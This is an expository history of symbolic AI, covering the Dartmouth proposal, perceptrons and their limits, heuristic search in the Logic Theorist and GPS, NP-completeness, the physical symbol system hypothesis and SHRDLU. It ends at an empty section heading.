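# Symbolic AI from 1956 to the 1990s: its ideas, its predictions and the AI winters

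## Symbolic AI and the conjecture behind the 1956 Dartmouth project

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) is the approach in which people write programs that manipulate explicit symbols according to explicit rules. Research began in the United States in the mid-1950s, and the wider field of AI got its name from a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. The symbolic approach dominated AI until the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field) collapsed.

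Several leading researchers in symbolic AI expected machines to match people at all intellectual work within a few decades at most, but no machine did so in that time. Funding rose and fell with expectations, and researchers call the steep falls AI winters. A distrust of forecasts of human-level AI carried over from this period into later arguments about AI safety, as did the picture of a dangerous machine as a program pursuing a goal that somebody wrote into it.

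### Rules and weights

Suppose a town clerk wants a program that works out who needs a dog licence. The clerk types in two facts and a rule:

- Rex is a dog.
- Ann owns Rex.
- If X is a dog and Y owns X, then Y needs a licence.

The program looks for facts that fit the conditions of the rule. "Rex is a dog" fits if X stands for Rex, and "Ann owns Rex" then fits if Y stands for Ann. Both conditions now hold, so the program adds "Ann needs a licence" to its store. Other rules can use that line, and the program can print the steps that led to it. The program doesn't use the meaning of "dog". It would reach the same conclusion if "K7" replaced "dog" throughout, because it only compares the shapes of expressions. It also draws only the conclusions that its rules allow. If the town exempts guide dogs but nobody has entered the exemption, the program will conclude that a blind person who owns a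 guide dog needs a licence.

Connectionism, the rival approach, uses networks of simple units that learn from examples. *One AI or Many?* (1988), by the mathematician Seymour Papert, describes the mechanism. Each unit takes in signals from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. The network learns by adjusting these weights.

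A single unit can handle the licence problem. Let x₁ be 1 if the person owns the animal and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the animal is a dog and 0 if not. The unit outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 give the right answer in all four cases. A procedure finds suitable numbers from past cases, which the clerk feeds in with their correct answers. It shifts the weights and the threshold a little after each mistake the unit makes, until the mistakes stop. The finished unit contains only three numbers, with no statement about dogs. A person can work out what three numbers do, but can hardly do the same for many thousands.

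### Main dates

Most of the dates below come from three columns by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*: *Conjoined Twins* (2023), *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) and *Between the Booms* (2024).

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Four researchers propose a summer project on "artificial intelligence" |
| 1956 | About twenty people attend the project at Dartmouth, most of them briefly |
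| 1958 | John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky start the group that becomes the MIT AI Lab |
| 1966 | The ALPAC committee publishes a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks |
| 1973 | James Lighthill, in a report for a British research council, opposes funding for ambitious AI work; the US Congress confines ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to work with a military use |
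| 1979 | American AI researchers found their own association, the AAAI |
| Early 1980s | Governments and companies pour money into expert systems |
| 1986 | Attendance at AI conferences peaks; David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish a way to train networks with several layers |
| Late 1980s | The expert systems market collapses and an AI winter begins |
| 1988 | Judea Pearl publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* |
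| 1995 | Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig publish a textbook that gives probability a central place |

### The 1955 proposal

The idea of a summer study came from McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a volume, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. For the summer study he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", so he chose the name "artificial intelligence". According to Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, he also wanted to keep the project separate from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from its assertive founder,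 Norbert Wiener.

Shannon signed the proposal, as did Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine to simulate learning by nerve nets, and Nathaniel Rochester, who ran information research at IBM. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence can in ..."

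The conjecture behind the Dartmouth project combines two claims, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely and that a machine can be programmed to carry out any precise enough description. A few lines after the conjecture, "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" adds that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the research problems in a summer.

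The practical claim does not follow from the conjecture. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, and a program that followed every line of play to its end would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the calculation. A description and a program can therefore both exist without giving anybody a useful machine. The words "in principle" also put no limit on how long people will need to find the description. Rochester made nearly this point in his own research plan, attached to the same proposal. He thought that either copying the brain or working on problems that demand originality would probably lead to a machine with originality in the end, but added that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take".

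Conversely, someone who believed that creativity could never be described could still expect ten good people to make progress on language between June and August. The disappointing summer was therefore no evidence against the conjecture, and even brilliant results would have supported it only weakly.

McCarthy and colleagues' case for a summer project also depended on their view of what was holding the work up. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If so, it made sense to bring clever people together rather than wait for better machines. In hindsight, their diagnosis looks at best half right. Haigh points out that the learning methods that succeeded decades later depended on vast amounts of computing power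 and training data.

The conjecture also leaves open which kind of program to write. A precise description of a learning network satisfies it as well as a list of rules about dogs does. Symbolic AI adds the hypothesis that the useful description is one in terms of symbols and rules. The proposal contains an early version of this hypothesis. It speculates that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture, but acknowledges that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples.

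This was only one of seven topics. In order, they were:

1. automatic computers and how to program them;
2. how to program a computer to use a language;
3. neuron nets, and how to arrange them so as to form concepts;
4. the theory of the size of a calculation, meaning a way to measure how much work a problem takes, since trying every possible answer is inefficient;
5. self-improvement, which the four thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out;
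6. abstractions, and how a machine might form them from sensory data;
7. randomness and creativity.

The individual research plans put even more emphasis on brains and learning. Shannon wanted to study brain models in simple environments and then move on to more complex ones. Minsky described a machine that would learn by trial and error, build an internal model of its surroundings and test solutions in that model before acting. Rochester had been simulating neuron nets on IBM's computers. McCarthy was the only one of the four whose plan centred on language.

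In his plan, Minsky hoped to have a model of his own learning machine "fairly close to the stage of programming" by summer 1956, meaning nearly ready for programming but not yet a working program. His dissertation described what he called a "very tentative proposal" for building the machine. Hertog (2026), in the Dartmouth alumni magazine, wrongly attributes Minsky's statement to McCarthy and presents it as a hope for the thinking machine as a whole.

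### The summer of 1956

The proposers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a November 1955 letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that was still hard to grasp clearly. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, supported their own researchers.

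McCarthy blamed the timing for much of what went wrong. The money came through in December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans. The project ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the attendance from notes kept by her husband, Ray Solomonoff, and Trenchard More, who both took part. Ray Solomonoff's list has twenty entries, one of which reads only "Shoulder's friend". Minsky, McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. A typical session had between three and eight people, and there were four throughout the fifth week.

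The participants did not find a common project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others about working on chess. Rochester was willing if there was nothing better, but Minsky strongly opposed it. Some of the discussion was prescient. W. Ross Ashby, a British cyberneticist, described a machine that rewired itself until it reached a stable state, and More pointed out that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its units. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy thought that search was the only real problem and that the task was to speed it up.

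McCarthy later judged the project's direct scientific result "meager". There was no joint work and no report. Results from running programs came only from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy traced two later pieces of work to the summer. Minsky suggested geometry as a domain in which a diagram could guide a proof, and Herbert Gelernter at IBM had built a geometry theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw and developed it into Lisp, which became a standard language for AI. Ray Solomonoff's summary was harsher, and listed an "idea of how poor most thought in this field is" among the things of value.

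The project's outcome does not clearly refute the claim that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer, because ten people never worked together for a summer. But getting them to do so was part of the plan, and the four organizers had rather taken for granted that researchers with strong ideas of their own would cooperate. The name "artificial intelligence" did last, and when McCarthy and Minsky said in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory at MIT, people were enthusiastic rather than puzzled.

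### How the field came to leave out neural networks

Neuron nets stood third on the list in 1955. By the 1980s, Haigh found, AI textbooks did not discuss them at all.

The change was partly intellectual. Minsky gave up on brain models and credited Ray Solomonoff, whose scheme for making predictions with symbols, he wrote, "completely replaced my older approach". Newell and Simon had arrived at Dartmouth with a symbolic program that worked. Institutions explain the rest of the change. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American AI centres, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, and all four won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in its first decade. Haigh describes how the leaders of AI drew firm boundaries in the 1960s that shut out approaches inherited from cybernetics. Newell recalled that the people working on brain-like systems ended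 up in electrical engineering departments and the AI people in computer science. Haigh also reports a citation analysis that fits this account. Connectionist work was more prominent than symbolic work into the early 1960s, but researchers cited it far less in the 1970s and 1980s.

Frank Rosenblatt was the best-known connectionist of the time. His Mark I Perceptron, built in the late 1950s with US military money, passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) analyses machines of this family. The perceptron it describes has a layer of units, each connected to some of the points of an image, and one output unit that computes a weighted sum of their outputs.

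The licence unit from above is enough to show the simplest limitation. It cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that gives a "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A "yes" for either input alone requires w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and a "no" when both inputs are 0 requires t ≥ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly gives a "yes" when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights avoids this error, so training cannot correct it.

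The book's theorems go well beyond this case. In an undated online comment, Minsky singled out two of them. To tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd, a perceptron must have units that receive input from every point at once. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs either a unit that receives input from the whole image or a number of smaller units that grows exponentially. These results undermined the appeal of the design, which was that many small local observations might add up to a judgement about the whole image. But Papert noted that a small perceptron easily tells triangles from squares, and that more than half of the book consists of findings in favour of perceptrons.

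Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with more layers share these limits. They judged that extending the design would be sterile, but they had no theorem to show it. One extra layer between input and output is enough to compute exclusive-or. Papert cites an experiment from the 1980s in which such a network learned the function after 2,232 training cycles, which he said could be seen as a triumph or as a sign of how laboriously the network learned. Minsky never accepted that later training methods had refuted the book, and he was right about the theorems, since they concern whether suitable weights exist and not how to find them. He also believed that many-layered networks without loops would still fail to recognise connected figures unless they had about as many layers as there were points, but he admitted that he had no decent proof of this.

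Many people nonetheless read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert acknowledged that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and a feeling that networks were taking money and effort for misguided practical applications. He blamed the misreading on AI researchers' habit of asking whether a mechanism is good or bad in general, whereas the book asked which tasks it is good for. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran puts more weight on institutions, arguing that the reading became official because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed legitimacy.

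That is probably a large part of the explanation, but researchers who left the subject around 1970 also had a sound practical reason. More layers would remove the limitations, but the field had no accepted way to train them until 1986. Meanwhile, the work continued under other names. Pattern recognition had long been a separate research community, much of it in engineering schools, and its members could continue independently of the AI laboratories.

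## Heuristic search: the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The symbolic programs that took over the field from neural networks treated thinking as a search through possibilities. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the two programs that did most to develop this idea, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver (GPS). The Logic Theorist, a theorem prover, was already working at the time of the Dartmouth project. They designed GPS to handle different subjects with the same methods.

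### States, operators and the combinatorial explosion

A search problem consists of a set of possible states, a start state, a set of operators and a test for the goal. An operator is an action that turns one state into another. The psychologist Anderson (1993) defines an operator by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the start state to a state that passes the test.

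In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three discs of different sizes sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them to peg C one at a time, using peg B as needed, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each arrangement of the discs is a state, and there are 27 states because each disc can be on any of three pegs and size determines the order on each peg. An operator moves the top disc from one peg to another if no smaller disc is already there. The shortest solution takes seven moves, and a computer can find it by trying every possibility.

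This is impractical for larger problems. With b choices at each of d steps, there are bᵈ paths, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Ten choices at each of twelve steps make a trillion (10¹²) paths. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported that the JOHNNIAC computer, which ran the Logic Theorist, performed about 15,000 operations a second. Even at one path per operation, it would have needed about two years to check a trillion paths, and about 21 years if the problem had one more step.

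A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search but does not guarantee a solution, because it may discard the only path that leads to the goal. Suppose a heuristic leaves only three of the ten choices at each step. Twelve steps then make 3¹² = 531,441 paths, which the same machine would get through in 35 seconds. But each further step still triples the number of paths, which is back to about 850 billion at 25 steps. The heuristic therefore roughly doubles the length of the problems that the machine can manage.

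Even a shortcut that never changes the result leaves too many lines of play in chess to search. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) puts the total at about 10¹²³, based on about 35 legal moves in a position and 80 moves in a game. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. At best it halves the exponent, which leaves about 10⁶¹ lines.

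### The Logic Theorist

*Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, derives mathematics from a few logical axioms. Its second chapter proves theorems about "not", "or" and "implies", such as "p implies not-not-p", where p stands for any statement. A machine could search for such proofs blindly by writing down the axioms, then everything that follows from them in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until it reached the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually type out all the books in the museum.

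The Logic Theorist starts from the theorem instead and works backwards. It has a store of axioms and earlier theorems, and three main methods for using them:

- Substitution: look for a stored theorem that becomes the target when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: to prove B, look for a stored theorem of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
- Chaining: to prove "A implies C", look for a stored theorem of the form "B implies C", then try to prove "A implies B". The same method also works from the other end, with "A implies B" as the stored theorem.

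Detachment and chaining replace the original problem with a new one, which the program attacks in the same way. Take "p implies not-not-p", which is theorem 2.12 in the book, and suppose that the store holds the axioms and theorem 2.03, "(p implies not-q) implies (q implies not-p)". A proof then needs three steps, and the following one uses each method once:

1. Detachment. With not-p in place of p and p in place of q, theorem 2.03 becomes "(not-p implies not-p) implies (p implies not-not-p)". The second half is the target, so it is enough to prove "not-p implies not-p".
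2. Chaining. One axiom is "(p or p) implies p", which yields "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". It is now enough to prove "not-p implies (not-p or not-p)".
3. Substitution. This is the axiom "q implies (p or q)", with not-p in place of both letters. The proof is complete.

The search is selective because the program tries only stored theorems whose form fits the target and skips the countless true statements unrelated to it.

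Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

The best evidence about why the Logic Theorist failed on the other fourteen theorems is that the time it needed rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in a proof, and it gave up after working for some time without success. Two further experiments with theorem 2.12 show how steep the rise was. With the earlier theorems in its store, the program found a one-step proof in about ten seconds. When Newell and colleagues left it only the axioms, it failed. When they put back theorem 2.03 as a hint, it found a three-step proof, but took fifteen minutes. The program depended heavily on earlier theorems, which Whitehead and Russell had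 already arranged in a helpful order.

This also affects how impressive the 73% is. According to the 1958 article, the program stored each theorem once it had proved it. The more detailed report, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), describes the program as starting each problem with all the earlier theorems, including those it had failed to prove. If so, the program could use a theorem in later proofs even after failing to prove it.

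Newell and colleagues estimated that exhaustive search would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. The comparison makes the program look better than it should, because the British Museum algorithm is a weak baseline. A truth table can also show whether a formula of this kind is a theorem, by checking that it comes out true for every combination of true and false for its letters. "p implies not-not-p" has one letter, so its table has two lines. The table doubles with each new letter, so this method also grows exponentially, but the theorems in the chapter have only a few letters. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed a related systematic method on an IBM computer, which proved all of *Principia*'s theorems in this branch of logic in a few minutes of calculation.

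Newell, Shaw and Simon cared more about explaining how people solve problems than about doing logic quickly. They counted the effects of order and hints as evidence that the program resembled a human solver, since people respond to both. That is fairly weak evidence, because any program that builds on stored results will do better when those results are useful. Their stronger argument was that the program worked, which showed that a definite set of simple processes was enough to find proofs. Until then, psychologists had been unable to show that the processes in any theory of problem solving were enough to solve problems.

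### Means-ends analysis in GPS

The Logic Theorist's heuristics applied only to logic, and its designers had found them largely by introspection. For GPS, which they began in 1957, they asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and tried to write a program that took the same steps. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) illustrates its main heuristic, means-ends analysis, with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start, so it needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the staff that he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

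GPS does this with three types of goal, each of which can set up goals of the other types:

- To transform one object into another, it compares them, picks the most important difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. It then tries to transform the result into the target.
- To reduce a difference, it looks in a table for an operator that affects differences of that kind, and sets up the goal of applying it.
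- To apply an operator, it checks whether the object has the form that the operator requires. If not, the missing precondition becomes a new goal.

One of the problems in the 1959 paper can be put into English. Let R mean "it is raining", P "Pat is in" and Q "Quinn is in". GPS has to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the two expressions. R comes first in one and last in the other, which is a difference of position. For this difference the table lists a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The expression has the required form, so GPS applies the rule and gets "(if not-P then Q) and R".
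2. It compares again. The left-hand parts now differ in their connective, "if" in one and "or" in the other. The first rule in the table for this difference turns "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)". To use it, GPS would first have to turn the left-hand part into an "or" expression. That is no easier than the difference it is trying to remove, so it drops the goal.
3. It tries the second rule, which turns "if A then B" into "not-A or B". This one fits. The two "nots" in front of P cancel out, and the result is "(P or Q) and R".
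4. It finds P and Q in the wrong order and swaps them. The new expression, "(Q or P) and R", is identical to the target, and GPS stops.

The whole process took sixteen goals, with one dead end. GPS had twelve rules for logic, and twelve choices at each of three steps would make 1,728 sequences. The actual number was larger, because GPS could apply many rules to parts of an expression as well as to the whole, and one rule allowed it to add any expression after an "or". A blind search would therefore have had infinitely many possibilities at the first step. GPS avoided nearly all of them by using means-ends analysis, which considers only rules that affect a difference it has found.

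Subgoals can reduce the search even more in long problems. Take the problem with ten choices at each of twelve steps, and suppose that the solver is given the states it should reach after the fourth and eighth steps. It then has three searches of 10⁴ paths each, or 30,000 paths in total instead of a trillion. But somebody or something has to find the right intermediate states. For this, GPS had a second heuristic, which its designers called planning, that solves a simplified version of the problem first and uses the solution as a guide. In logic, the simplified version ignores the "nots", the order of the letters, and the difference between "and", "or" and "if". Planning would not help with the example about Pat and Quinn, because every step there concerns a detail that the plan leaves out.

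### How general was it?

Newell and colleagues chose the name General Problem Solver because they had separated the problem-solving methods from the subject matter, so that the same methods could work on different subjects. A person still had to supply the subject matter in a form that GPS could use. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) gives the size of each part in words of computer memory. The general core took up 4,700 words, the part for logic another 2,100, and the part for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle 900.

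In that puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries there.

| Subject | Problems | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic logic | Turning one expression into another, as in the example with sixteen goals | Twelve operators, six kinds of difference, their order of importance, a table of which operators affect which differences |
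| Trigonometry | Identities such as (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, with 33 goals | Operators for factorising, simplifying and rewriting functions, four kinds of difference, automatic handling of order and grouping |
| Missionaries and cannibals | Getting all six people across | A special routine for crossings, a test for forbidden states, routines for comparing states |

Only two subjects, logic and the river puzzle, were finished in GPS-2-2. By the end of the 1960s, George Ernst and Newell had a later version working on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and simple integrals.

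People helped GPS more by ranking the differences in order of importance than by listing the operators, since a human player of the Tower of Hanoi also needs to know the legal moves. In this puzzle, the right ranking is close to the solution. If the position of the largest disc matters most, GPS will first try to move that disc to peg C. To do so, it must get the smaller discs out of the way on peg B, which is the same puzzle with one disc fewer. LibreTexts' *Means–Ends Analysis* gives this as the general recipe: move all but the largest disc to B, move the largest to C, then move the others on top of it. Somebody who follows it does not have to search. With the opposite ranking, every small disc that reaches peg C blocks the larger disc that should go underneath.

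The missionaries and cannibals puzzle is difficult for a different reason. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. After the fifth crossing, four of the six people are on the far bank, and the sixth crossing has to bring two of them back. A program that always tries to reduce the number of people still to cross will tend to avoid that move, so a person has to choose differences that permit it.

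People also had to choose the representation before GPS started work, because it could not choose one itself. Recording where each of the six people is, and where the boat is, gives 128 states. If only the boat's position and the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank are recorded, there are 32 states, of which only 20 are safe. The computer scientist Saul Amarel analysed this puzzle in detail to find out how the choice of formulation affects the efficiency of a mechanical solver.

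The designers wrote that it would not be difficult to have GPS work out the table of connections for itself by comparing each rule's input with its output. That seems right for logic, where the written form of a rule shows what it changes, but it does not help with choosing the states or ranking the differences. The designers also acknowledged that breaking a goal into easier ones is not a universal method. Chess fits the scheme of objects and operators, but none of the chess or checkers programs written up to 1959 made essential use of subgoals.

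GPS was general in the narrow sense its designers intended, because one core served several subjects. Later planners, including STRIPS, adopted its means-ends analysis. But a person had to turn each new subject into a well-defined search problem before the program could begin, so GPS lacked the kind of generality that matters for human-level AI and for the forecasts Simon was making in the same years. Newell assumed that tasks come in large classes that share facts, heuristics and operations, and the guide's instructions for adding a class have about twenty headings.

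Memory limited GPS as well. Each goal took up 100 to 150 words of memory, and the working space was 16,000 words at most, so fast memory could hold no more than about 160 goals at a time. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes much of Newell's later career as an effort to overcome the inflexibility of these early programs.

### What complexity theory added

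In the 1960s, researchers could still reasonably hope that some ingenious heuristic would eliminate the combinatorial explosion. In the early 1970s, complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size, made this look unlikely.

Many search problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. It may take years to find a route that visits fifty cities within a given distance, but anybody can add up the distances in a proposed route. Theorists call a method fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if there is a fast method for checking a proposed answer. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every other problem in NP. Researchers soon found NP-complete problems in scheduling, routing and many other fields.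 They had no fast method for solving any of them, and most concluded that none existed, though nobody had proved it.

In 1971, theorists proved for the first time that a problem was NP-complete. The problem, which comes from propositional logic, the logic the Logic Theorist used, is to decide whether any combination of true and false for a formula's letters makes the formula true. A formula is a theorem exactly when no combination makes its negation true. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP holds, no method can decide quickly in every case whether a formula is a theorem. The difficulty is then not only due to the truth-table method, whose table doubles in size with each new letter.

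Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who recalls that when people in the field applied these ideas to their own work, the key problems in problem solving, game playing, planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be NP-complete or worse. Chess, generalized to boards of any size, is one of the worse cases. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. The combinatorial explosion, which James Lighthill made his main charge against AI in 1973, was therefore a real obstacle that faster computers would not remove.

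But these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is both fast and right on every instance of a problem, though many of the instances that people care about may be easy. Neural networks, the rival approach to AI, are an example. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem about networks with just two hidden units, which lie between the inputs and a single output unit. Deciding whether any weights make such a network classify every example in a given set correctly is NP-complete. By then researchers had been training larger networks for several years, using methods that often found good weights but were not guaranteed to.

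## The physical symbol system hypothesis and the evidence from microworlds

The Logic Theorist and GPS solved problems by transforming expressions made of symbols. Newell and Simon came to think that all general intelligence works this way, in people as well as in machines, and they presented this idea in their Turing Award lecture in October 1975. People usually date the idea to 1976 because the lecture was published that March. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) called it the physical symbol system hypothesis and stated it as follows: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

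### The terms of the hypothesis

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, which they call an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Two further abilities give the expressions a use:

- Designation: an expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object.
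- Interpretation: the system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

On an ordinary computer, a file name designates a file, because the machine can use the name to open or delete it. If the file contains a program, the machine can also interpret it, which means running it. Newell and Simon also require that any symbol can designate any expression, that the machine has an expression for everything it can do, and that it can create and change expressions freely. Expressions must last until something changes them, and their number must be practically unlimited. General-purpose computers come close to this description, and Newell and Simon thought that a machine defined by Lisp came closer still.

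Newell and Simon use "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action. A system meets this standard if, in any real situation, it can act in ways that suit its goals and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. The standard concerns behaviour and does not address consciousness.

"Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could show general intelligence if organised in the right way. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Either claim could be true without the other. A human-level AI made of hand-written rules would confirm sufficiency, but brains might still work differently. A human-level AI that was not a physical symbol system would refute necessity but not sufficiency. Failed projects can make sufficiency look less likely or less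 useful, but they cannot strictly refute it, since a better way to organise the symbols may always exist.

Both claims are stronger than the claim that a computer could be intelligent by some method. If physics allows an exact description of what a brain does, then a computer with enough time and memory can simulate it, whatever the brain's design. Newell and Simon stressed that they were going far beyond this argument, because their claim was about the design. But their claim reduces to the weaker one if every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who say that on this reading "sufficiency is a given" for anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic. To be worth testing, the hypothesis has to be about symbols that stand for things, as "block" stands for a block.

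Newell and Simon compared the physical symbol system hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which is important even though many diseases have other causes, because it helps researchers know what kind of cause to look for. The comparison fits a more modest hypothesis than theirs, because they claimed that a physical symbol system is necessary for general intelligence, and a single exception would refute that claim.

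Newell and Simon acknowledged that they had no proof of the hypothesis and that their case rested on evidence. To support the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, they pointed to psychology, where programs such as GPS reproduced some of what people did when they thought aloud while solving problems. This evidence is biased towards the hypothesis, because thinking aloud records only the thought that people can put into words, and logic exercises are already made of symbols. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of a worked-out rival in their favour, since they found behaviourism and Gestalt psychology too imprecise to explain how anybody performs a complex task. They did not discuss neural networks as a rival, which shows how thoroughly the field had dropped that approach by 1975.

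Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was the programs themselves. They described a steadily widening area of work that now included language, vision and robot arms, and wrote that any limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent". Much of the work on language and robot arms took place in microworlds.

### A table of blocks

A microworld is a deliberately simplified domain, such as blocks on a table, in which a program can have all the relevant facts. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that microworlds were appealing because a small enough world kept the combinatorial explosion within what a computer could handle. A generation of researchers at MIT worked on microworlds under Minsky's direction.

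A small world also let a program have deeper knowledge of its subject. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an earlier MIT program, STUDENT, which turned algebra problems written in English into equations. It treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of a variable. If the problem later asked how many people buy things from Tom, STUDENT could not connect the two, because it had no knowledge of customers or buying.

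Terry Winograd's own program, SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis, became the most famous microworld program. The user typed English sentences, and SHRDLU typed replies while a screen showed a simulated arm moving blocks, pyramids and a box. It took 10 to 15 seconds over an average sentence. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, prints a dialogue with 44 numbered inputs, the first of which is "pick up a big red block". According to the philosopher John Copeland, whose comments appear in *SHRDLU the Robot*, the scene contained a small red block and a large one with a green cube on top. SHRDLU dealt with the command roughly as follows:

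1. Parsing. The grammar program finds a command with the verb "pick up" and the noun group "a big red block".
2. Turning the noun group into a search. Another program translates it into instructions to find an X such that X is a block, X is red and X is big. Because of the word "a", any such block will do.
3. Checking the model of the table. SHRDLU stores the scene as a list of facts, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2", along with the position of each object. The search runs through this list and finds the large red block.
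4. Running the verb. The dictionary entry for "pick up" is itself a small program, which first checks whether the sentence is about one object or several. For one object, it sets up the goal of grasping it and raising the hand. For "pick up all of your toys", it would pack them into the box.
5. Planning the move. The arm can't take the red block while the green cube is on it. The procedure for clearing a block finds the cube in the list of facts and calls a procedure for getting rid of things. That procedure calls another, which looks for an empty place on the table, and so on down to the one that moves the hand.

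SHRDLU then printed "OK". The subgoals in the last step resemble those of GPS, but GPS had to look for a suitable operator in its table of differences. Winograd had written into each SHRDLU procedure which other procedures it should call.

The steps overlap more than the list suggests, and Winograd considered this overlap the most important part of the design. Later in the dialogue he typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Syntax alone cannot settle whether "on the block" describes the pyramid or is part of its destination. SHRDLU first took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single noun group. Because "the" calls for a particular object, the program searched the model for one before it had finished parsing the sentence. It found no blue pyramid on a block, so it went back and took "on the block in the box" as the destination.

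SHRDLU also kept a record of its goals, which it used to explain its actions. When Winograd asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, it replied that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. Each time he asked "why" again, the program gave the next higher goal, until it answered, "because you asked me to."

SHRDLU manipulated symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, because some of its expressions designated blocks and it interpreted others as procedures for moving them. It was therefore evidence that symbols are sufficient for a conversation about a table of blocks, though many researchers hoped they would be sufficient for more than that.

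### Why SHRDLU stayed on its table

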